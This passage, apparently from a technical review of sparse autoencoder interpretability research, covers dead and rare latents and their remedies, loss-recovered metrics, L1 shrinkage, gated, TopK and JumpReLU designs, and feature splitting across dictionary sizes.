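2. It computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. It gave each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with twice the loss was therefore four times as likely to be picked.
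4. For each dead latent, it drew one input using these probabilities, scaled it to length one, and made it the latent's new dictionary direction.
5. It used the same vector as the latent's encoder row, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set the latent's bias to zero.
6. It reset the optimizer's running averages for every weight it had changed.

The new direction matches an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so the latent can improve the reconstruction as soon as it fires. The latent's short encoder row makes it fire weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to other latents. The procedure still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and using it too often made training diverge.

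Nanda's random resets lack this advantage, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given error vector. A reset latent can therefore usually contribute almost nothing, and training soon starts to switch it off again. Bricken and colleagues give no figures for how much better their procedure worked.

Nanda thought his simpler method might explain his large group of rare latents. Other possible causes include his larger dictionary, less thorough shuffling, and batches half the size of Anthropic's.

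The timing of the resets helps explain why none of his latents were completely dead. He kept resetting rare latents for most of the run, whereas Anthropic stopped after the first tenth of training and never reset the latents in A/1 that died later.

### Thousands of latents with the same encoder direction

Nanda found that nearly all his rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. The cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and the average row for the rare latents was above 0.95 for 97.5% of them. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together, which would be more than 9,000 latents active on a single token.

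Their dictionary directions had no such pattern, and Anthropic's researchers later described them as indistinguishable from random. This is strange, because if thousands of latents detect the same thing, one dictionary direction should be enough to represent it. Nanda noted that the latents might not fire on exactly the same inputs, since two latents with the same encoder row but different biases have different thresholds, but he remained confused.

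He then trained a second autoencoder on the same model with a different random seed. Its rare latents also shared a direction, and the cosine similarity between the two average directions was 0.96. Two random directions would have a similarity close to zero.

He could not work out what the direction meant. The texts with the highest values had little in common, and edits that seemed irrelevant to the meaning lowered the value. The direction wasn't concentrated on a few neurons or a few output tokens, though it was somewhat correlated with tokens that begin with a space. It also didn't match the average MLP activation or the main directions along which the activations vary.

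Finally, Nanda tried to get rid of the rare latents by training a new autoencoder whose weights he kept at right angles to the shared direction. It still developed rare latents, which clustered around a different direction.

### Is the direction real?

The shared direction may reflect something real in the language model. The main evidence is the agreement between seeds, which initially led Nanda to favour the idea. But the two autoencoders also had the same architecture, training loss and kind of training data, so they could share an artefact. When the direction was forbidden, the rare latents settled on another one, which also counts against it being one particular feature. Removing all the rare latents lowered the loss recovered by only one percentage point, so whatever they represented mattered little to the model's predictions.

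Bricken and colleagues had already concluded that ultra-low-density latents seemed to be an artefact of training the autoencoder, partly because almost none of these latents were interpretable. However, they had not identified the cause.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the rare latents were still dying when training ended. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so it dies more slowly as it fires less often. For example, a latent that fires on one token in 10 million would fire only about 800 times during A/1's entire training. This fits Anthropic's observation that longer training kills more of the ultra-low-density latents.

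Dying latents might also share a direction for the same reason. A latent's encoder row and bias define a flat boundary in the space of activations, and the latent fires only on inputs on one side of it. If training mainly pushes a latent to fire less, the best boundary puts almost all the data on the side where it doesn't fire. Every dying latent could move towards that same boundary, wherever it started, and so could the dying latents of another autoencoder trained on the same model.

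This would account for most of Nanda's other findings:

- **No clear meaning.** Training chose the direction because few inputs lie beyond the boundary. Those inputs need not have anything else in common.
- **A replacement direction.** There may be several boundaries with nearly all the data on one side, so forbidding the best one leaves others.
- **Unrelated dictionary directions.** When a useless latent fires, training changes its encoder row to stop it firing and its dictionary direction to stop it interfering with useful latents. These are different goals, and nothing makes the two vectors align.

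The commenter also checked the dot product of each latent's encoder row and dictionary direction. If a latent represents a real signal, this should be close to 1, so that the encoder reads back roughly the amount that the decoder adds. Anthropic's ordinary latents score close to 1, while its rare ones are spread widely around zero. The commenter found much the same pattern in Nanda's dictionary, but its rare latents lacked the large negative biases of Anthropic's. One would expect such biases in latents that training is switching off.

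Nanda found the argument persuasive, but it doesn't fit one of his own observations. The commenter predicted that the rare latents would fire less and less often as training went on, whereas Nanda had seen his fire more often after about 1.6 billion tokens. They eventually fired on more than one token in 100,000, the threshold below which his code reset them. Neither the comment nor Anthropic's later explanation accounts for this increase.

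In a follow-up on gelu-2l, the two-layer relative of his first model, Nanda used the same settings and got few ultra-low-density latents but some completely dead ones. One of the autoencoders, probably the one for the final layer, had no dead latents either. His settings therefore don't always produce a large group of rare latents. The dead latents fit the idea that rare latents are partway to dying, since these may have finished dying. But Nanda had also switched from the neuron activations to the MLP's output, so he couldn't tell whether the new model or the new location caused the change.

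### Anthropic's explanation

Templeton, Batson and Henighan followed up on Nanda's finding in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. They found that the rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on a small number of neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents have similar weights on those neurons but also have large weights on others.

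Like the commenter, the researchers argued that if a latent never learns a useful dictionary direction, training pushes it down whenever it fires, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. They attributed the agreement among the remaining weights to neurons whose values hardly change from token to token. The encoder's input is x − b, the activation vector minus the shared bias, so such a neuron's entry in x − b is nearly constant, and a weight on that entry works like an extra bias.

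Suppose a neuron's value is always close to zero and its entry in b is 0.1. The encoder then always receives about −0.1 from that neuron. A weight of 2 on it lowers the latent's input by about 0.2 on every token, which has the same effect as lowering the latent's own bias by that amount. So whenever training reduces a latent's activation, it also increases such weights. Every dying latent receives the same nearly constant inputs, so they all end up with similar weights.

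This reconciles the first two readings. Training produces the rare latents, but the language model determines which neurons are weakly active, so two autoencoders trained on it learn the same direction. This explanation may also account for the lack of large negative biases in Nanda's rare latents, because their encoder weights could have had the same effect as such biases.

Anthropic's researchers describe a small number of neurons, which does not fit easily with Nanda's finding that the direction was not concentrated on a few. A "small number" might still mean dozens, or the explanation might fit his model less well than it fits Anthropic's. In the note, the researchers say they confirmed some implications of their account on larger models, but they give no measurements. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

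### Giving dead latents a gradient

Templeton, Batson and Henighan concluded that the underlying problem was the L1 penalty killing latents before they found a useful direction. The previous month, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton had introduced ghost gradients, the technique that Bloom tried to use on GPT-2 small, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024. Resampling replaces a dead latent's weights all at once. Ghost gradients instead provide a continuous training signal:

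1. The program finds the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens and computes the error r that the live latents leave.
2. It runs the dead latents alone, with the exponential function in place of the ReLU.
3. It scales their combined output to half the length of r.
4. It measures the squared difference between r and this output, rescales that to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the total.

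Training then turns the dead latents towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Because the dead latents' output is shorter than the error it is trained to match, training also tends to raise their inputs until they activate normally.

Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead latents with ghost gradients, and often none. With resampling, more than half the latents in a very large autoencoder could be dead. Ghost gradients roughly double the computation, but Jermyn and Templeton argued that this often takes less computation than training a larger autoencoder in which half the latents are dead.

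Enthusiasm for ghost gradients soon faded. In February, Tom Conerly reported a bug in Anthropic's code that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing it made the training loss worse, and the team did not understand why. Ghost gradients had helped a great deal on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March, Anthropic announced that other changes to training had made several of its earlier techniques unnecessary.

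Anthropic published the new recipe in April. It used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and fewer than 1% of latents were dead, meaning inactive for 10 million samples. Two of the changes fit the earlier diagnosis. The L1 coefficient started at zero and rose to its full value over the first 5% of training, which gave latents time to find a direction before the penalty took full effect. Each encoder row also started out parallel to its dictionary direction, so a latent initially detected the same thing it added to the reconstruction. In addition, the encoder no longer subtracted the decoder bias, which removed the mechanism Anthropic had blamed for the shared direction. But the team had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which ones kept the number of dead latents low.

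### OpenAI's auxiliary loss

OpenAI's researchers developed a simpler relative of ghost gradients for their TopK autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call it AuxK. Latents count as dead if they have not fired for 10 million tokens. At each training step, the program selects the dead latents with the highest inputs, usually 512 of them, and uses them to predict the error e that the main reconstruction leaves. If their prediction is ê, the full loss is

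‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

The selected latents receive a gradient even though they are too weak to enter the main reconstruction. AuxK reuses most of the main reconstruction's computation, so it increases total computation by only about 10%. Gao and colleagues also initialized each encoder row parallel to its dictionary direction, and found that this initialization and AuxK together were mostly responsible for the low number of dead latents.

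| Autoencoders | Remedy | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, very large | Resampling | Can exceed 50% |
| Anthropic, early 2024 | Ghost gradients | Very few, often none |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | New recipe, without either | Under 1% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, 2 million latents | None | Up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, 16 million latents | AuxK and parallel starting directions | 7% |

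The last two rows come from different language models, so the fall from 90% to 7% is not a precise measure of the remedy's effect. But 7% is still impressive, because larger autoencoders usually have more dead latents and this one was eight times as large.

Resampling also worked fairly well in OpenAI's tests. When Gao and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small for comparison, resetting dead latents four times left about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders had, or fewer. Resampling seems to be weak mainly at large sizes.

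Anthropic also still had trouble with large dictionaries. The April recipe had worked for dictionaries of up to several million latents, but Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest *Scaling Monosemanticity* dictionary were live, which means about 65% were dead.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025, Anthropic had changed its method again. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes autoencoders that use JumpReLU, which leaves a latent's value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The training loss includes a penalty on latents that don't fire, which the team found extremely helpful against dead latents. A typical latent is inactive on nearly every token, so the penalty applies almost all the time and its coefficient has to be tiny (0.000003).

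The team also set each latent's starting bias so that each input would initially activate about 10,000 latents. In a dictionary of a million, each latent would start out active on about 1% of inputs. Every latent therefore receives gradients at the start of training, and the sparsity penalty rises gradually over the whole run. Resampling, by contrast, intervenes only after latents have died.

Outside Anthropic, researchers still use the older remedies. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) calls dead latents a persistent challenge and lists auxiliary losses and resampling as the existing remedies. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies the auxiliary loss AuxK to autoencoders for a weather-forecasting model. Dead latents took much longer to revive in the autoencoders that allowed fewer active latents at once, and in some they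 never fully revived.

The cutoffs also still vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that latents active less than 0.01% of the time may count as dead, but says the threshold should depend on the setting. The 0.01% threshold is the same as Nanda's cutoff of one in 10,000, and would make about 60% of his dictionary dead, although he reported no dead latents.

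The number of latents that die can depend as much on the model being studied as on the remedy. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained with the same settings and auxiliary losses on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3.

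The paper attributes the difference to dimensions with extreme values, which can push the average activation vector far from zero. Before any training, latents whose encoder rows point roughly along that average fire, but those pointing the other way are dead because they receive a negative input on everything. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also start dead because other latents always have higher values. Dead latents can revive if the autoencoder's bias gradually moves to cancel the average's offset from zero. But when the offset is large, the bias would have to move too far, and 75% to 90% of latents stayed dead even after 2 million training steps.

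Starting the decoder bias at the typical activation and subtracting it before the encoder, as Anthropic did in 2023, should remove much of such an offset. If so, the subtraction may have kept many latents from being dead at the start, as well as giving the other, dying latents their shared direction. The contrast with AlphaFold3 also suggests that GPT-2 was an easy case, so a low count of dead latents in GPT-2 is a poor guide to how the same recipe will work on another model.

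## Which training choices changed the reconstruction loss?

The sparsity penalty has the best-documented effect on reconstruction. An autoencoder with a weaker or better-designed penalty preserves more of the language model's predictions. Evidence about the effects of most other choices, such as the amount of training data or whether the encoder and decoder share weights, is largely anecdotal.

### Why 79% and 92% can't be ranked

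Anthropic's run A/1 recovered 79% of the loss and Nanda's autoencoder recovered 92%, but the layers they reconstruct differ in size, activation function and training text. The L1 coefficients look similar, at 0.004 for the series that includes A/1 and 0.003 for Nanda, but they don't guarantee similar sparsity. The balance between sparsity and reconstruction also depends on how large the activations are and whether the code sums or averages the squared error. Bricken and colleagues plotted L0 against loss for their runs, so an L0 from Nanda would have shown which run to compare with his.

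Sparsity alone can make a 12-percentage-point difference in the share of loss recovered. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained several ReLU autoencoders on the MLP output of layer 16 in Pythia-2.8B, all with the same number of latents and differing only in the L1 coefficient. The sparsest, with an L0 of 11, recovered 66% of the loss, and the least sparse, with an L0 of 80, recovered 78%.

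Even at the same L0, scores from different layers still wouldn't be comparable, because zeroing some layers raises the loss more than zeroing others. In the same model, autoencoders on the MLP outputs of layers 16 and 20 had L0 values of 22 and 21, and each raised the loss by about 0.012, but the layer 16 autoencoder scored 71% and the layer 20 autoencoder scored 91%.

### Measuring from the average

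Nanda's results also show how much the score depends on its baseline. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, he reports that replacing the layer's activations with their average recovers 25% of the loss. This average is the same for every token, so it carries no information about the text. An autoencoder can learn it as the decoder bias without using any latents.

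To measure from the average instead of from zero, subtract 25 points from both the score and the maximum:

(92 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 67 / 75, or about 89%

The correction is small for high scores but larger for low ones. There is no such figure for Anthropic's model, but if the average also scored 25% there, A/1's 79% would become 72%.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found an extreme case in Gemma-7B, a larger model from Google. One autoencoder on an attention layer had an L0 of 0.0, so its latents almost never fired, but it scored 121%. Its output was nearly constant, and the model predicted text better with a constant at that layer than with its own activations. The researchers attributed this to a difference between their text and the text Google had trained Gemma on. A high score can therefore be almost uninformative about the latents.

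### Anthropic's set-up and the Pythia set-up

Robert Huben, a co-author of the Pythia paper, listed the differences between his team's method and Anthropic's in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023).

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 1 | 6 or 24 |
| Parameters, leaving out token embeddings | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) | 19 million or 300 million |
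| Part of the model | MLP activations | Mainly residual stream |
| Activation vectors for training | 8 billion | About 10 million |
| Encoder and decoder matrices | Separate | Shared |
| Biases | Encoder and decoder | Encoder only |
| Dead latents | Reset during training | Not reset |

The two papers differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of any one choice. Evidence on each choice has to come from other sources.

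**Training data.** Anthropic used about 800 times as many vectors, but its finding that more data made latents sharper was subjective. The effects of data and learning rate are also hard to separate, because lower learning rates reduced Anthropic's training loss only when training ran long enough.

The outside evidence is mixed on how much data is enough. Nanda saw his loss recovered improve throughout a run of 2 billion tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who used the same one-layer model and two larger ones, found their loss curves flattened after just over a billion. But their runs on the one-layer model ended after about 1.2 billion vectors (300,000 batches of 4,096), so they could easily have missed a slow improvement after that. Both results suggest 10 million vectors is too few for a large dictionary. The Pythia team's dictionaries were much smaller, though, and nobody in these studies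 varied the amount of data while holding everything else fixed.

**Part of the model.** Huben points out that MLP activations have just passed through an activation function and are mostly positive, while the residual stream is close to linear. The rest of the model also depends on the two to different degrees. At layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, a ReLU autoencoder on the residual stream (L0 of 43) raised the loss by 0.43, while one on the MLP output (L0 of 36) raised it by only 0.011. The residual-stream autoencoder still had the higher loss recovered, at 96% against 74%.

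Nanda's proposal to train on the MLP's output should also help, because the squared error would no longer count dimensions that can't affect the model's predictions. But a latent's direction would no longer show which neurons it involves. Nanda guessed that the output would contain much the same features as the activations. He trained his later MLP-output autoencoders on a different language model, so they don't test how the change affects reconstruction.

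**Biases.** A decoder bias lets the autoencoder reproduce the average activation for free. Without one, as in the Pythia set-up, latents have to supply the average and incur the L1 penalty for doing so. Anthropic also subtracted this bias before the encoder. That doesn't allow the autoencoder to compute anything new, because

E(x − b) + a = Ex + (a − Eb)

and a different encoder bias would have the same effect. It can still change the course of training, since every update to b then also shifts the encoder's input. Anthropic's evidence was that autoencoders failed on toy data with a constant offset until the team added both biases. This is a test with known answers, but it doesn't measure how much the biases helped on a language model.

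### Should the encoder and decoder share weights?

The argument for separate encoder and decoder weights is that detecting a feature and representing it are different tasks. The decoder direction represents what the feature adds to the activation vector. The encoder direction measures how much of the feature is present, and the best direction for that may differ if features overlap.

Suppose two features have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, an encoder that uses d₁ to detect the first feature gives 0.6 instead of 0. Using (1, −0.75) fixes this, because its dot product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. The best direction for detecting the first feature therefore differs from d₁, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.8.

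In an autoencoder with shared weights, a negative bias can suppress a false reading, but it would also weaken the correct ones.

The median cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder directions of Nanda's ordinary latents was 0.5, with a second cluster at about 0.75. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the two are clearly related but not equal after training. Nanda took this as evidence for using separate encoder and decoder weights. The result fits the interference argument, but it doesn't show that separate weights reconstruct better. Some of the difference may also have no effect, since encoder weights on nearly constant neurons act only as an extra bias.

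The Pythia team gave several reasons for sharing weights in the discussion below Huben's post. Aidan Ewart said his co-author Hoagy Cunningham thought shared weights were closer to how an MLP might read a feature, with a simple dot product. Ewart was unsure, because separate weights let the encoder subtract one feature's reading from another's, as in the example above, which could help remove noise.

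Ewart also warned that a more powerful autoencoder isn't necessarily better. Anthropic had found that a stronger dictionary learning algorithm could reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but that its dictionaries worked less well. An autoencoder might find patterns in the activations that the language model can't use.

Huben argued that shared weights make it simpler to remove a latent. Suppose a latent with direction X has an activation of 5, and a researcher subtracts 5X from the activation vector. If X is also the encoder direction, running the autoencoder again gives that latent an activation of zero (ignoring the biases), and the reconstruction loses 5X, apart from interference with other latents. If the decoder uses a different direction Y, the reconstruction loses 5Y even though the researcher subtracted 5X from the input.

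Huben wanted to choose the design that gave more interpretable latents, but he thought the available measures were too crude. Anthropic based its case for separate weights on inspecting trained dictionaries, not on a published comparison of the two designs.

### What the L1 penalty costs

The L1 penalty has to be strong enough to produce sparsity, but it also causes shrinkage in the latents that remain. The earlier one-latent example needs two changes to fit Anthropic's training: the code averages the squared error over n entries, and the latent should fire on only a share p of tokens. If its true strength is s and its activation is f, its contribution to the average loss is

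p [ (s − f)² / n + λf ]

which is lowest at f = s − nλ/2.

The latent therefore falls short of its true strength by the same amount, whatever that strength is. With Anthropic's 512 neurons and a coefficient of 0.004, the shortfall is about 1.02. A strength of 6 would become about 5, a strength of 2 would become about 1, and any strength below 1.02 would become zero. These figures are a rough guide to A/1 because real latents overlap.

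The result doesn't depend on the share p, so rare and common latents should shrink equally. But in an experiment on Pythia-70M, common latents needed more correction than rare ones, so the one-latent case doesn't fully explain the shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by finding the number γ that gives the lowest squared error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A value of 1 means no shrinkage on average. For ReLU autoencoders on one attention layer of Pythia-2.8B, γ fell from 0.85 to 0.78 as they raised the L1 coefficient from 0.00003 to 0.00008. At 0.78, the reconstructions would need to be 28% larger to fit best.

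A strong penalty also seems to damage the dictionary itself. To test this, the researchers discarded each encoder and used a search algorithm to approximate each activation vector with a limited number of dictionary directions. This removes the effect of shrinkage, because the search chooses new strengths for the directions. When the search could use only about 10 directions, dictionaries trained with a weaker penalty (L0 around 100) reconstructed better than those trained with a stronger one (L0 around 10), even though the stronger penalty was meant to produce that level of sparsity.

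Too strong a penalty can also kill latents, as in Nanda's first attempts, but reducing it doesn't reliably keep them alive. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues lowered the coefficient from 0.00009 to 0.00001 on the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, the share of live latents fell from 98% to 5%. They described the death of latents as unpredictable.

### Correcting the activations afterwards

The simplest remedy for shrinkage is to keep the trained autoencoder and make its activations larger. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to the problem and proposing to fine-tune the decoder. The encoder stays frozen, so the same latents fire on the same tokens. Fine-tuning adjusts the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent, without an L1 penalty.

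On Pythia-70M, this lowered the squared error by about 9% and removed about 24% of the increase in perplexity that the autoencoder had caused. With the scaling factors alone, the reductions were 6% and 16%. Retraining the encoder as well made many more latents fire, because there was no longer a penalty to keep them off.

Most of the error therefore remained after the correction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test on Nanda's one-layer model, gelu-1l. They froze the directions of a ReLU autoencoder and learned new scales and offsets for its activations. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from a new architecture, so they concluded that the new architecture also learns better directions.

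### Gated autoencoders

In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, the same number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Suppose a feature usually gives a reading of about 2 when present, and noise often gives readings of up to 1 when it is absent. A threshold of 1 removes most of the noise, but the ReLU also subtracts that threshold from every reading above it, so a true reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling every activation corrects this reading but turns a reading of 3 into 4. The autoencoder needs to set readings below 1 to zero and leave the others unchanged.

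A gated autoencoder does this by computing two numbers for each latent:

gᵢ = eᵢ·(x − b) + aᵢ

hᵢ = rᵢ eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ

The latent fires only if the gate gᵢ is positive, and its activation is then ReLU(hᵢ). Both numbers use the same encoder direction eᵢ, but the second has its own scale rᵢ and bias cᵢ. The training loss has three parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so it doesn't directly shrink the activations. But the reconstruction error can't train the gates, because switching between on and off provides no gradient. With only the first two terms, training would push the gates towards zero. The third term prevents this by requiring the positive gate values to also reconstruct x. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so this extra task doesn't affect the dictionary.

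Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared this design with ReLU autoencoders on gelu-1l, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Each training step of a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents. The gated ones still recovered more of the loss at any given L0 on gelu-1l and at every site they tested in Pythia-2.8B. These pairs come from Pythia-2.8B:

| Part of Pythia-2.8B | ReLU: L0 | ReLU: increase in loss | Gated: L0 | Gated: increase in loss |
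|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 16 | 79.8 | 0.0087 | 38.3 | 0.0087 |
| Attention output, layer 4 | 24.2 | 0.0105 | 24.7 | 0.0060 |
| Residual stream, layer 16 | 42.7 | 0.433 | 37.5 | 0.246 |

In the first row, the gated autoencoder does equally well with half as many active latents. In the other two rows, it reduces the damage by more than 40% at a similar or lower L0.

Part of the advantage may come from how L0 counts latents. ReLU autoencoders tend to have many very weak activations, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge that removing these weak activations after training might close some of the gap.

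To test whether the better scores came with less interpretable latents, raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B without knowing which kind of autoencoder each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This is good evidence that the gated latents are not much less interpretable, but it doesn't establish that they are more interpretable.

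### TopK and end-to-end training

OpenAI's TopK method has no L1 penalty, so training can set the active latents to whatever values best reconstruct the input. Gao and colleagues reported a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than with ReLU autoencoders. Fixing the number of active latents also makes it easy to compare two runs at the same L0, but the autoencoder must then use as many latents on a simple token as on a complicated one.

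End-to-end training changes the objective instead. In 2024 Dan Braun, who co-wrote the Conjecture report, and his colleagues trained autoencoders to preserve the language model's output probabilities rather than its activations at one layer. This training doesn't reward using latents for details that don't affect the output. It should improve the loss recovered at a given sparsity, because it optimizes almost directly for what that score measures. For the same reason, a high score is weaker evidence that the latents match what the layer represents. The method also takes more compute and can't use stored activations alone, because each training step has to run the later layers and calculate gradients through them.

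### How well tested are the recipes?

The comparison of gated and ReLU autoencoders is the strongest evidence here, because the researchers trained both kinds on the same models and compared them across a range of L0 values by varying the L1 coefficient. They also changed parts of the gated design one at a time on gelu-1l. Letting the third term of the loss train the decoder made the results worse, which supports the idea that the sparsity penalty should influence as few parameters as possible. Giving the gates and activations separate encoder directions did not help.

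Anthropic's original advice is less certain. Bricken and colleagues say that theory and experiments support their training changes, but that they made the changes at different times and that the changes can interact. They therefore offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for each change instead of rigorous tests.

Comparing single runs can mislead even when they differ in only one setting. On layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00075 at the same L1 coefficient of 0.00003 raised the loss recovered from 91% to 96%. On layer 13, with a coefficient of 0.00005, the same change lowered it from 98.7% to 97.7%. L0 also rose in the first case and fell in the second, so we can't tell from either pair whether one learning rate gives a better trade-off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that resampling dead latents tends to raise both L0 and the loss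 recovered, which makes settings harder to compare.

### The choices in use by 2025 and 2026

No single recipe has become standard, but newer ones often avoid the plain L1 penalty. The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 uses JumpReLU, which makes its encoder mathematically equivalent to a gated one with shared encoder directions. Anthropic's sparsity penalty for a latent with activation f and a dictionary direction of length one is

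λ tanh(4f)

The penalty rises steeply for small activations but levels off for larger ones. At an activation of 1, the pressure to shrink is about 1/750 of what it is near zero, so strong activations hardly shrink. The full formula multiplies the activation by the length of the latent's dictionary direction. Training can therefore no longer reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer, and the lengths don't have to stay at one.

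As in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, the encoder and decoder have separate weights that start out parallel, and the encoder doesn't subtract the decoder bias.

Anthropic also rescales the activations so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions. The same penalty coefficient should then have roughly the same effect in models of different sizes, which was not true of the coefficients Nanda and Anthropic used in 2023. The team says it has not extensively tested all these decisions separately. Other groups still fix the number of active latents, as in the 2025 study of a weather model.

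## Did larger dictionaries split features, and did reruns find the same ones?

Larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small split the latents of smaller ones. They also contained latents for features the smaller ones had missed, and some that combined several simpler latents. When researchers retrained an autoencoder from a different random start, between 30% and 94% of its latents reappeared, depending on its size and design.

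### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues illustrated feature splitting with base64 text. Their dictionary of 512 latents has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In run A/1, with 4,096 latents, three latents together cover the same text. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. The third latent's pattern wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The dictionary of 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

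The split between letters and digits matches a difference in which tokens can follow them. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit token can't come next. In line with this, the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does.

Splitting also helped explain some latents that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries often have a latent that fires on every instance of one token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. A model can learn what usually follows a token without using its MLP, so it has no reason to represent the token alone in the MLP. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many P latents, each for a different context and with a different effect on the model's predictions.

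One conjecture is that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of features. Related features would form clusters with similar directions because they lead to similar predictions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broader latent. The exact dictionary size would then matter little, and a small dictionary would summarize the ideal one.

Bricken and colleagues also noted that latents sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so they didn't form a simple tree. Some features might need several dimensions, like a position on a surface. A larger dictionary could then keep dividing the surface more finely without approaching a final list of features.

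### Eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size by training eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. They used the same training text, number of tokens and L1 coefficient as Joseph Bloom, a co-author, had used for his earlier GPT-2 autoencoders. The table shows five of the eight. Its figures for loss recovered are measured from the average activation instead of from zero.

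| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The first doubling of the dictionary size cut the squared error by 18% and the last by only about 5%. To find out what the extra latents were doing, the team computed each latent's maximum cosine similarity (MCS) with the latents in the next smaller dictionary, the measure the early replications had used. Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 879 had an MCS above 0.7 with the dictionary of 768, and the other 657 had no close counterpart there.

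The team then added each of the 1,536 latents to the smaller dictionary, one at a time. If a latent carries new information, the reconstruction should improve. If it duplicates something, the autoencoder counts that information twice and the reconstruction should get worse. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, gives the results:

| | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
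|---|---|---|
| No close counterpart (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Close counterpart (879) | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the latents in the larger dictionary that had no counterpart in the smaller one captured information the smaller one missed. For example, one latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary fires on words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. Both dictionaries reconstructed less accurately when the "make sure" latent was active, but the increase in error was twice as large for the smaller dictionary. This is evidence that a small dictionary leaves some features out altogether.

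The cutoff of 0.7 works less well for latents with a close counterpart. Almost a third of them also reduced the error, so they may carry some new information too. The researchers call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for the larger Gemma 2 2B. They saw the same two groups in that model and in Pythia-410M, but did not test MLP or attention layers.

Some latents split much as Anthropic had described. The 768-latent dictionary has a latent for days of the week in general. Its direction is close to the average of seven latents in the 49,152-latent dictionary, one for each day. Other latents respond to several days.

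Replacing a group of latents with the corresponding group from a larger dictionary almost always lowered L0, so much of the extra capacity went into describing the same information with fewer active latents. To isolate the new information, the team built a dictionary using only the latents that were new at each size, then retrained its decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed better than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But these stitched dictionaries activate more latents per token, and an ordinary autoencoder with a weaker L1 penalty would also reconstruct better, so the comparison doesn't show that stitching is a better way to train.

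### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. Simpler latents seem to have combined into a more specific one, which is the opposite of splitting. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, would describe a blue square by activating both "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents could give every combination its own latent, so only one would have to be active.

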